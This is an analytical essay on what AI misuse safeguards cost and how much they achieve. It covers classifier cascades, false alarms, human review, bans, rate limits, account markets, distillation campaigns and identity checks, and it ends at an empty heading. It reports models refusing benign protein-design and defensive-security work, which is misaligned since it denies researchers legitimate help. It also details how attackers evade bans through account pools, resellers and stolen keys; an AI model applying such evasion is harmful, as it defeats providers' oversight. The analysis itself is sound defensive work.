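Google's work on Gemini provides some outside support for the savings. Its researchers reached a similar design and put probes into production, though their article covers only requests related to hacking, not weapons or the model's answers. They note that screening everything with another model as capable as the one being guarded could double the cost of the service. Their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

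Google's cascade differs from Anthropic's in using two thresholds. The probe passes exchanges that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one, so only the uncertain cases in between go to the larger model. Such a cascade made fewer errors than the classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the formula implies that only around 2% of the screening work went to Flash. The error rate was lowest when the cascade sent about 8% of cases to the larger model. Many of the error bars overlap, so the exact ranking of these systems is uncertain.

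The researchers combine several kinds of error into one score, and the weights matter a great deal. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and Google wants almost never to flag an ordinary user. By this score Flash has an error rate of 2.04%, and the probe that the researchers selected is close behind at 2.64%. The two look less alike in the separate results for each kind of attack:

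| Share of attacks missed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long requests | 6.06% | 3.03% |
| Conversations of several turns | 13.51% | 26.25% |
| Automated red-teaming | 20.65% | 42.46% |

A provider that replaced Flash with the probe would save nearly all of its screening cost, but would miss about twice as many attacks in the last two rows. An attacker facing only the probe would have a 42% chance of getting past it on each try, and so would need between two and three attempts on average, not counting refusals by the model itself. The researchers say their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Google's results therefore support the claim that probes make screening cheap much more strongly than the claim that cheap screening stops a determined attacker.

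The researchers also show that some of the cost can move from running a safeguard to training it. Probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones, and Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens. Training on long requests solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. They got similar accuracy from a redesigned probe trained only on short requests.

### When low computation hides other costs

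Academic researchers have measured the overhead of quite different defences, most of which change the prompt, ask the model to reflect, or query it several times. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven of them on six small open-weight models. SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each request, had the highest overhead. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it used about six times as much time and energy as the undefended model.

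Some of the other defences used little extra energy but made the model less useful. Self-Defend has the model examine a request before answering. On Llama it used 8% more energy and cut the share of unsafe requests accepted from 7.5% to 1.5%, which compares well with SmoothLLM, but the model's accuracy on a set of health questions fell from 53% to 14%. A perplexity check, which rejects text that a language model rates as improbable, used 9% more energy. With it in place, Llama fully refused 43% of ordinary safe requests, up from 1.6%, and still accepted 7% of unsafe ones.

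Zhang, Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend such simple rules as the default for general-purpose assistants, because they are cheap and preserve accuracy on exam questions. That recommendation is hard to accept when, by their own figures, the assistant turns away two in five ordinary customers, which is expensive for any company selling it.

A defence can appear to save money by making the model less useful. Retokenization, which breaks a prompt into different tokens before the model reads it, cut energy use by more than half on Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model. But answers were about half as long, and full refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.8% to 40.2%. Refusals are usually short, so some of the saving probably came from refusing requests. Compute figures are therefore comparable only between systems that give equally useful answers.

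We can't infer a large provider's overhead from these measurements, because the models were small, the hardware was a single research server, and none of the eleven defences was a probe or a modern cascade. The measurements do show that a 1% overhead depends on particular designs and can't be expected of safeguards in general.

### Paying for refusals the model would have made anyway

Claude, Gemini and other commercial models already refuse many harmful requests on their own. A provider deciding whether to pay for a classifier needs to know how many harmful requests the model would answer without it, which can be far fewer than the number the classifier blocks.

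Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how easily a guard's blocks get confused with the model's own refusals. They put a guard model called WildGuard in front of two open-weight models and sent 100 encoded harmful requests in each test. The guard returns a fixed message when it blocks a request, so they could count its blocks separately. When the guard read the requests as the attacker had sent them, it blocked 28 to 30, and the model refused another 34 to 44 of the rest. The guard therefore accounted for 41–45% of all refusals, including its own blocks. Crediting it with all of them would more than double its apparent contribution.

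The guard's share was 99% when the researchers let it read the plain request behind the encoded one, which no deployed guard could do. Its share was 0% when the harmful request was in a kind of input the guard can't read. A table that reported only total refusals would not distinguish these three cases.

Even the separate count of blocks doesn't measure what the guard adds, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. In another of their tests, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent to a Qwen model, but only 3 would have succeeded without it. If screening a request costs an assumed one cent, each block costs one cent and each prevented success costs 33 cents. The same guard could be worth many times more on a model that answers most harmful requests.

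Anthropic's 2025 test avoids this mistake by comparing the same model with and without classifiers. Adding the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But Anthropic filled the test with prompts known to work well against language models, so Claude alone refused only 14% of them. Claude would refuse most requests from clumsier attackers anyway, so against them the classifiers would add less protection for the same computation.

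### Who pays when attempts multiply?

A provider that screens every exchange spends most of its screening money on harmless traffic. In the example of a company with a $1 billion annual running cost and a 1% screening overhead, the company spends $10 million on screening even in a year without attacks. If each exchange costs half a cent to run, the company handles 200 billion exchanges a year, and an attacker who makes 500,000 attempts adds 0.00025% to that total.

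The attacker's exchanges cost more than average to screen because most of them will go to the second stage. Screening all 500,000 at that stage costs $450, at 18% of half a cent each. Running the model costs another $2,500. The attacker pays $5,000, so the provider profits from the attack if it charges for blocked requests. It may also save a little by cutting blocked answers short. Human review of the flagged exchanges could easily cost more than all of this computation.

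An attacker therefore can't use automation to raise the provider's screening costs faster than its income. Automation also spreads the fixed cost of screening over more attacks. If all attackers together made a million attempts a year, the provider would spend about $10 on screening per attempt, compared with about one cent if they made a billion. This supports screening every exchange when attacks are automated, at least against misuse where each success adds harm. The argument is weaker for an attacker who needs only one answer and may not care how many attempts the classifier stops first.

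All this assumes that attackers pay for what they use, but someone with a stolen access key doesn't. Suppose the key costs $50 and lasts for 500,000 attempts before anyone notices. The key's owner gets the $5,000 bill. If the provider refunds it, the provider has still spent $2,950 on running the model and screening the requests. The attacker's cost per attempt falls from one cent to a hundredth of a cent. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt, the cost per success falls from $1,000 to $10, even though the classifier is as accurate as before. Free accounts have a similar effect up to their usage limits, and so do flat-rate subscriptions, where extra attempts cost nothing once the attacker has paid the monthly fee.

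## What do false alarms and human review cost?

Suppose a provider handles a billion exchanges a day, and one in ten million is harmful. A good classifier catches 95 of those 100 harmful exchanges. But if it flags 0.05% of all traffic, it produces 500,000 flags a day, and only about one in 5,300 is correct. These numbers are assumptions, but any search for something very rare has the same problem.

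When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Security engineers call this the *base-rate problem*. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and raised only one false alarm a day, a rate of about 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real.

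Let h be the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

When h is tiny, catching more of the harmful exchanges barely raises the share of flags that are right. Catching all 100 would raise it from one in 5,300 to one in 5,000, while halving the false positives would raise it to about one in 2,600. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in ten million. Flags are right much more often for common kinds of misuse. If one exchange in 100,000 belongs to a scam, roughly one flag in 50 is right.

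### Paying people to read the flags

If each flag takes five minutes to review, 500,000 flags a day require about 42,000 hours of work, or about 5,200 full-time reviewers. At $30 an hour, this would cost $1.25 million a day, or about $13,000 for each harmful exchange found. Running the model at half a cent per exchange costs $5 million a day, and screening that adds 1% to that costs $50,000. Reviewing every flag would therefore cost 25 times as much as the screening.

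The readers would probably also miss some of the 95. Someone who reads 96 flags a day would see a correct one about once every 55 working days. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He found no such experiments in computer security.

An automated attack makes the labour problem worse. The 500,000 attempts in the previous section cost the attacker $5,000 and the provider $450 to screen. If the classifier flags 95% of them and people read every flag, the review costs almost $1.2 million. A provider can rent more computing power within minutes, but it can't hire and train thousands of reviewers that fast. Unread flags then pile up, which may delay the review of a more dangerous user.

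The attack also eases the base-rate problem, because almost half of that day's flags are now correct. But after reading a few of the flags the attacker triggered, a reviewer learns very little from the other 475,000.

### Reading by account or by sample

If the attempts came from 100 accounts, a reviewer could read a handful of flags from each and decide whether to ban the account. At half an hour per account, this would take 50 hours instead of nearly 40,000. Grouping accounts that seem to belong to one attacker would save more time.

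A provider can also wait until an account has several flags before reviewing it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for a similar dilemma in network security, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Suppose the billion daily exchanges come from 50 million users, and the provider reviews only accounts with at least three flags in a month. An honest user gets 0.3 false flags a month on average. If these occur at random, 0.36% of users reach three, so the provider reviews about 6,000 accounts a day. At half an hour each, the reviews take 3,000 hours a day instead of 42,000.

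Some users trigger false alarms more often than others, though. A virologist's ordinary work may set off a classifier every week, so the accounts with three flags would include many researchers. And someone who needs only one harmful answer may never be flagged three times.

Sampling has a similar weakness, since reading a random 1% of the flags takes about 420 hours a day and finds, on average, one of the 95 harmful exchanges. It therefore does almost nothing against misuse that needs only one success. But it can work well against misuse that needs many, because a scammer with 500 flagged letters has a 99% chance that reviewers will read at least one of them.

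### Reviewing with language models

Providers already leave much of this work to models. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several specialised Claude models that run at the same time, each used to detect a particular kind of harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists reasoning models among its detection tools and says staff "may review flagged content", but does not commit them to reviewing all of it.

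Screening flags with a model before people review them could cut the cost of handling 500,000 flags a day from $1.25 million to $72,500. Suppose the model reads each flag for two cents and passes 5% of the harmless ones and 95% of the harmful ones to a person, who reviews them for $2.50 each. By the cascade formula, the cost per flag is $0.02 + 0.05 × $2.50, or 14.5 cents. About one in 280 of the flags that reach a person would be correct.

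It is unclear whether models are that accurate on real flags. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on online abuse, reports that GPT-4 achieved an F1 score above 0.75 on standard benchmarks. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of abuse caught, and a perfect score is 1. If a third of a benchmark's examples are abusive, a good score on it is weak evidence of how a model would perform on a queue in which one flag in 5,300 is right. The queue is also harder to judge, because it contains only harmful exchanges and harmless ones that a classifier has already mistaken for harmful.

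GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models probably do better, but some of the problems in the survey don't come only from limited capability. The same model could rate a sentence as harmful with one prompt and neutral with another, and models with safety training, such as GPT-3.5, tended to label text abusive when it wasn't. A reviewing model with that tendency would repeat the classifier's false alarms instead of correcting them.

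Cost varies with how much text the model reads. In a study of financial texts that Kath and colleagues cite, giving the model only the most relevant 2.2% of the available examples saved around $700 on one test set without reducing accuracy. Kath and colleagues consider general-purpose models too unreliable to make high-stakes decisions automatically if the models have no task-specific training or examples. They are more positive about models that summarise evidence and draft explanations for human reviewers.

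### Wrongful bans and appeals

A provider that bans accounts automatically can use appeals to find its mistakes. This saves labour because most banned users never appeal, but honest users lose service in the meantime and have to do some of the work of correcting the error. The table combines Anthropic's figures from July 2026 with those it published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

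| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed 25 times as many bans. Its detection may have become less accurate, but the kinds of bans may also have changed. Both of its 2026 reports list breaches of its usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on supported countries as grounds for action. The totals don't separate these grounds, so many of the bans may have nothing to do with a classifier's judgement of an exchange.

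The figures also leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. For the latest period, it would be 42,000 if only users who won their appeals had been wrongly banned, or about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. Someone who runs thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal, which suggests a number well below 1.2 million, but some honest users don't appeal either.

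The success rate also depends on who judges the appeal. On social media, an independent European appeals body sided with users in 59% of the roughly 3,000 cases in which it could see the disputed content, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Tumblr itself approved 42% of user appeals in the second half of 2025, according to *Appeals by Reporters*, published by its owner, Automattic. Neither rate applies to AI accounts, because these disputes often concern single posts and reach the appeals body only when a user persists. Still, they show that a low reversal rate is weak evidence of accurate bans when the provider reviews its own decisions.

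Appeals take fairly little time to process. Handling 398,000 appeals in six months, at 15 minutes each, takes about 550 hours of work a day, a little over 1% of the time needed to read every flag in the example.

### Harmless work that looks dangerous

Wrongful refusals fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein design tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the target. In one task, the targets were a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. On a small set of benign prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%.

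Such rates are consistent with Anthropic's own test, in which its classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 concerned protein design and the provider refused half of those, they would add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall refusal rate can therefore be very low even when a product is nearly useless to one profession. Automation also makes refusals worse for researchers, because a single refusal can halt a whole chain of tasks. A program with ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of refusal, finishes only about 60% of the time.

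Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling dangerous targets from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with *Youden's J*, which is a model's refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus its rate on benign ones. The score is 1 if a model refuses every dangerous target and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing dangerous targets.

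The measure counts every refusal of a dangerous target as correct, which is debatable, since those prompts also described legitimate research. Strictness had some benefit. On 15 separate requests that openly aimed at harm, all four Claude models refused every time, while Mistral Large 3 refused once in 75 attempts. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals in the main test carried the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute them to the service around the model rather than the model itself. The study covers only protein design, a small part of biology, and its authors all work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence.

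False alarms also affect computer security. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models they tested refused 12.2% of the prompts, including 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none about reading logs. These counts include vague or evasive answers. The models date from 2024, so the rates may not describe current products.

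Students who stated that they were authorised got more refusals, 21.8% compared with 11.6%. The claim itself probably caused some of them, because when Campbell and colleagues rephrased the prompts to leave it out, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Students may also have mentioned authorisation mainly when the task sounded dangerous. The claim is unreliable evidence, since an attacker can type the same sentence. Honest defenders therefore need some way to prove who they are outside the conversation, and checking that proof also costs money.

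### Protection that every user pays for

Some safeguards make every answer less useful instead of trying to detect misuse, so every harmless exchange is in effect a false positive. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such measures against distillation. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters stood in for the provider's product, and an attacker trained a smaller Qwen model on its answers to 10,000 prompts.

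Most of the measures did little to stop the copying. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones cut the product's own mathematics score by almost a quarter, while the copy's score fell by about one percentage point. Only removing the reasoning, so that users saw just the final answer, had a large effect. The copy's accuracy in mathematics fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, but the product's own fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Limiting answers to 1,024 tokens lowered quality for users by only about 1.4%, averaged over three tests, but the copy kept 98.5% of its performance.

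The drop to 12.6% is suspiciously large. The product had written its full solution before Jiang's software removed the reasoning, so the final answers should have been right about as often as before. The software looked for markers such as "the answer is" or an equals sign, and it may often have extracted the wrong text. If so, a provider that hid the reasoning more carefully would lose much less accuracy, though its users would still lose the explanation. The attacker would also have trained on garbled answers, so the experiment may overstate the protection.

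Training on unprotected answers also didn't improve the smaller model's mathematics score, which went from 68.4% to 67.8%. The experiment therefore can't show whether a length limit would protect a product that is far ahead of the attacker's model. Jiang tested only one pair of related models and an attacker who trained on every answer without filtering. An attacker who discarded bad answers would probably do better.

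### Where to set the threshold

The provider chooses the threshold, the score above which a classifier blocks or flags an exchange. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but raises more false alarms, and each additional catch brings more false alarms than the last because the classifier catches the obvious cases first. The provider should keep lowering the threshold only while the benefit of another catch outweighs the burden of the false alarms that come with it.

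The table is for the provider discussed earlier, with 100 harmful exchanges a day. Its figures are based on the assumption that a wrongful block takes five minutes of a user's time, worth $5, and that a silent flag costs 14.5 cents because a model reviews it first.

| Traffic flagged | Harmful exchanges caught | Extra flags per extra catch | Cost per extra catch, blocking | Cost per extra catch, silent flagging |
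|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80 | 1,250 | $6,250 | $180 |
| 0.05% | 95 | 26,700 | $133,000 | $3,900 |
| 0.2% | 98 | 500,000 | $2.5 million | $72,500 |

Suppose blocking a harmful exchange prevents $100,000 of harm on average, while detecting it later prevents only $20,000 because the user already has the answer. The provider should then block only the most suspicious 0.01% of traffic and silently flag the next 0.04%. Flagging any more traffic, even silently, would cost more than the harm it prevents.

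Silent flagging doesn't always justify a lower threshold. If people read every flag at $2.50 each, moving from 0.01% to 0.05% costs about $67,000 per extra catch, far more than the $20,000 of harm each catch prevents. The savings from silent flagging depend as much on cheap review as on not interrupting users.

Youden's J would be a poor guide to the threshold because it ignores how rare misuse is. A setting that catches 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones has a J of 0.94, higher than the 0.80 for the first row of the table, but it would produce ten million flags a day.

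The table gives every harmful exchange the same value, which can be misleading when attackers automate. Blocking 95% of a scammer's attempts instead of 80% quadruples the cost per success and may make the scam unprofitable, so a lower blocking threshold may be worth the extra false alarms. Silent flags raise that cost only if a ban follows, but unlike refusals, they don't show attackers which attempts were detected.

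## How much do rate limits, bans and identity checks cost an attacker?

A ban costs an attacker about the price of a replacement account. At ten cents an account, bans are a small running expense, but at $50, the same bans from the same classifier can make an attack unaffordable. The effect of rate limits also depends on this price, because an attacker with many accounts can stay within the limit on each of them. Identity checks work mainly by making accounts more expensive.

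### Slowing one account

A limit of 60 requests an hour lets an account send 1,440 requests a day. At that speed, one account would need about 458 days for the 660,000 queries in UK AISI's automated search, while 100 accounts would need less than five days. An attacker who wants to make N attempts within T hours, under a limit of r requests an hour, needs this many accounts:

N / (rT)

The 100 accounts would cost $10 at ten cents each, or $500 at $5 each, and the attacker can reuse them in the next attack without paying again. If the provider cut the limit to six requests an hour, those costs would rise to $100 and $5,000. But an honest programmer whose coding agent sends a request every few seconds would reach that limit within a minute.

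The problem of one attacker posing as many users is older than chatbots. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) considered networks that give the same job to several computers so that one faulty machine can't do much harm. This protection fails if a single machine can pose as many. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having equal resources. An AI provider is a central authority and can refuse anyone an account. But if it checks only a phone number or a payment card, one person can hold thousands of either and open an account with each.

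### Adding bans to the bill

Bans make accounts wear out. Let c be the cost of an attempt, f the share of attempts that the provider flags, k the number of flags that triggers a ban, and A the price of an account. An account lasts k/f attempts on average, so each attempt uses up f/k of an account, and

cost per attempt = c + fA/k

UK AISI's $330 search would have used up 33,000 accounts, as in the earlier example, if half of its queries had been flagged and every ten flags had led to a ban. At $5 each, the accounts would have cost $165,000. At ten cents each, the whole search would have cost about $3,600, including the accounts. The novice with less than $30,000 could afford the search at ten cents an account but not at $5.

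Bans also raise the scammer's cost per letter, which is 20 cents when a classifier blocks 95% of attempts. If every block counts as a flag and ten flags bring a ban, that cost rises to 39 cents with ten-cent accounts and to $9.70 with $5 accounts. A ban policy can therefore do more than a better classifier against this kind of misuse if accounts are expensive enough.

A provider can raise the attacker's costs by banning accounts sooner. Banning after a single flag would make the search ten times as expensive, but it would also ban many honest users. In the earlier example of a provider with 50 million users, each user gets an average of 0.3 false flags a month. If these occur at random, banning after one flag would remove about a quarter of all users every month, and banning after three would remove 180,000. Banning after ten would remove almost nobody by chance, though people whose ordinary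 work looks dangerous could still reach that number.

The formula also assumes that the ban takes effect at once. If a person has to approve it, and that takes a day, an account running at 60 requests an hour sends another 1,440 requests before the ban. The search then needs about 450 accounts instead of 33,000, and at $5 each they cost about $2,300 instead of $165,000. With a limit of 600 requests an hour, 46 accounts would be enough. So a rate limit that does little by itself can still be valuable alongside bans, because it restricts how many requests an account can send before anyone acts on the flags.

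### What an account costs

Many platforms text a code to new users to check that they have a phone. Vendors with large stocks of SIM cards sell the use of their numbers to receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of the vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms. The index covers 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper behind it.

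Over the year to July 2025, a phone verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The two account prices in the search example are close to the Japanese and British averages, so the choice of country alone could change the bill from $3,600 to $165,000. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Such rules do little to protect a provider that accepts phone numbers from many countries, because an attacker can buy numbers wherever they are cheapest.

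Buying a verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If a buyer pays 26 cents per try, even for failures, a working account costs $1.24 at the first success rate and no more than 29 cents at the second. Much of the difference comes from the kind of phone number used. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms have learned to recognise and block them, while numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's.

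Each of these prices covers only one check. An account on a paid AI service may also need an email address, a payment card and an internet connection that doesn't arouse suspicion, so ten cents is best treated as a minimum. But an order for 33,000 accounts would probably not strain the market, because vendors keep millions of verifications available for the United States and Britain. Even before national elections, when the researchers suspect a surge in demand from influence campaigns, average prices rose by only 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp.

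### When nothing looks wrong

In distillation, a single request can look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. A provider could hardly ban a customer for sending that. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts would be stronger grounds for a ban, but no single account sends them all.

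When f is close to zero, the ban term in the formula almost disappears. If the provider flagged one such request in 10,000 and banned each $5 account after ten flags, bans would add $800 to the cost of 16 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic attributed about that many exchanges, made in breach of its terms and regional restrictions, to three Chinese AI companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

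By Anthropic's count, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or one for every 670 exchanges. Under the assumptions above, bans for flagged requests would have used up only 160 accounts. The companies may have spread their traffic over extra accounts as a precaution, or Anthropic may have banned many accounts for reasons other than the content of their requests. Even so, 24,000 accounts at $5 each would have cost $120,000, or less than a cent per exchange.

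Fraud can be equally hard to detect from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted, describes a network of dating apps on which Claude played about three-quarters of the people users could meet. Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and it stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Classifiers that judged each exchange separately would have given the provider few reasons to ban anyone.

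### The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba

The copying continued after the February announcement. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, of an even larger campaign. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

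By September, the count for May to July alone had passed 151 million exchanges. The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added together. The average rose from about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first count to about 1.6 million in the second. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but there is no sign that bans were shrinking the campaign.

Anthropic describes two main pools of accounts. When it banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. An attacker who keeps accounts in reserve loses hardly any time to a ban. At $5 an account, replacing the first pool would have cost about $25,000. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

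That is about 860 exchanges per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. It would have fitted within a limit of 60 requests an hour, and a coding agent can produce as much for an honest customer. In other campaigns in the two accounts from June and September, the traffic per account was lower still:

| Campaign, as attributed by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
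|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, April to June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

The averages count every account as active for the whole period. If bans closed most accounts early, the accounts in use on any given day were busier than the last column shows. But even at ten times Moonshot's average, an account would make only 60 exchanges a day, so a limit low enough to stop that campaign would also have stopped many ordinary users.

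Accounts were probably a minor expense for the largest campaign. Assuming an exchange costs five cents at the normal price, 151 million exchanges would cost about $7.6 million. The 25,000 accounts would add $125,000 at $5 each, or less than 2%. At $50 each, they would add $1.25 million, which a company that wants to train a leading model might still pay.

The counts are all Anthropic's own, and outsiders can check very little of the evidence behind them. Anthropic says it identified the companies in the February case from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical signs, with some corroboration from industry partners. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the companies it accuses and, in its June letter, asked Congress to penalise Chinese labs responsible for distillation attacks and to close gaps in the export controls on chips.

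Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond to a request made outside normal business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not responded to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In its September report, Anthropic accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from third parties.

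On 8 September, three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reported that none of the six immediately responded. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (National Law Review, 2026). Much of this reply concerns whether the copying is legitimate, and it has less bearing on whether bans can stop a determined copier. Anthropic's figures on that second question are, if anything, an admission against its own interest.

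### Resellers and stolen access

Many users of Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it go through resellers, and so do the labs that distill it. These resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

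A reseller spreads the cost of bans over all its customers. Suppose a network sells a million exchanges a day and loses 1,000 accounts a day that cost $5 each. Bans then add half a cent to the cost of each exchange. A customer who wants one dangerous answer doesn't have to buy an account, and bears almost none of the loss if the request gets one banned. The flags on a reseller's account may also come from several unrelated people. Anthropic found one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

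Stolen cards and keys remove the usage charge as well. In the earlier example, a $50 stolen key cut the cost per success from $1,000 to $10, and the owner or the provider paid the difference. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key stolen from an established business may have a much higher rate limit than a new account, and it is probably harder to ban because the ban would also interrupt an honest customer's work.

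Accounts can be shared without being stolen. The US agencies accuse Chinese companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In this case, a rate limit directly affects the price of each exchange, because it sets how many exchanges the monthly fee buys.

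How long a ban keeps an attacker out may matter more than the price of a new account. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Some of the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partner services that retain no data.

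Still, the safeguards changed what the operator sold. The platform's developer saw the researchers as customers who disliked being blocked, and built the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' models. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese lab, similarly gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Both cases suggest that blocking can hinder even an attacker who has all the accounts he wants. How much this protects the public depends on how good the alternatives are.

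### Checking who the user is

A service can check users' identities when they sign up or only when something looks wrong. Anthropic waits until something looks wrong. For instance, when it detects signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, its systems can ask users to verify their identity and ban those who fail.

Checking the identity of only users who are flagged three times in a month costs far less than checking everybody. At an assumed $2 per check, checking 50 million users would cost $100 million. Checking the 180,000 who get three false flags in a month would cost $360,000 a month, or about $4.3 million a year. Those users could keep their accounts by proving who they are, whereas under a strict ban policy they would have to appeal.

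However, an identity check triggered by suspicion costs an attacker no more than a ban, because an attacker who finds the check too expensive to pass can abandon the account and buy another at price A. The check hurts the attacker only because mistakes do less harm to honest users, so the provider can act sooner. If the provider asks for identification after three flags instead of banning after ten, the search that cost $165,000 with $5 accounts costs $550,000. With ten-cent accounts, it costs about $11,000, still within the novice's budget.

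An identity check at sign-up raises A. If a usable false identity costs $50 (again an assumption), the 33,000 accounts cost $1.65 million even under the lenient policy of ten flags. A person who buys only one answer from a reseller would still pay little, but the reseller would need a new identity for every account it lost. If the network that loses 1,000 accounts a day had to pay $50 to replace each one, bans would add five cents to the cost of every exchange instead of half a cent. The reseller would then have to raise its prices or screen out customers who attract flags.

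Identity checks can also turn away honest users. Some have no suitable document, and others, such as a dissident or a patient with an embarrassing question, may not want to give their name. If 2% of new customers gave up at the check and each was worth $20 a year, a provider that signed up ten million people would lose $4 million for each year those customers would have stayed, in addition to the $20 million for the checks. A thief who uses a company's key avoids the check, because the company has already passed it.

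### Research that a classifier can't judge

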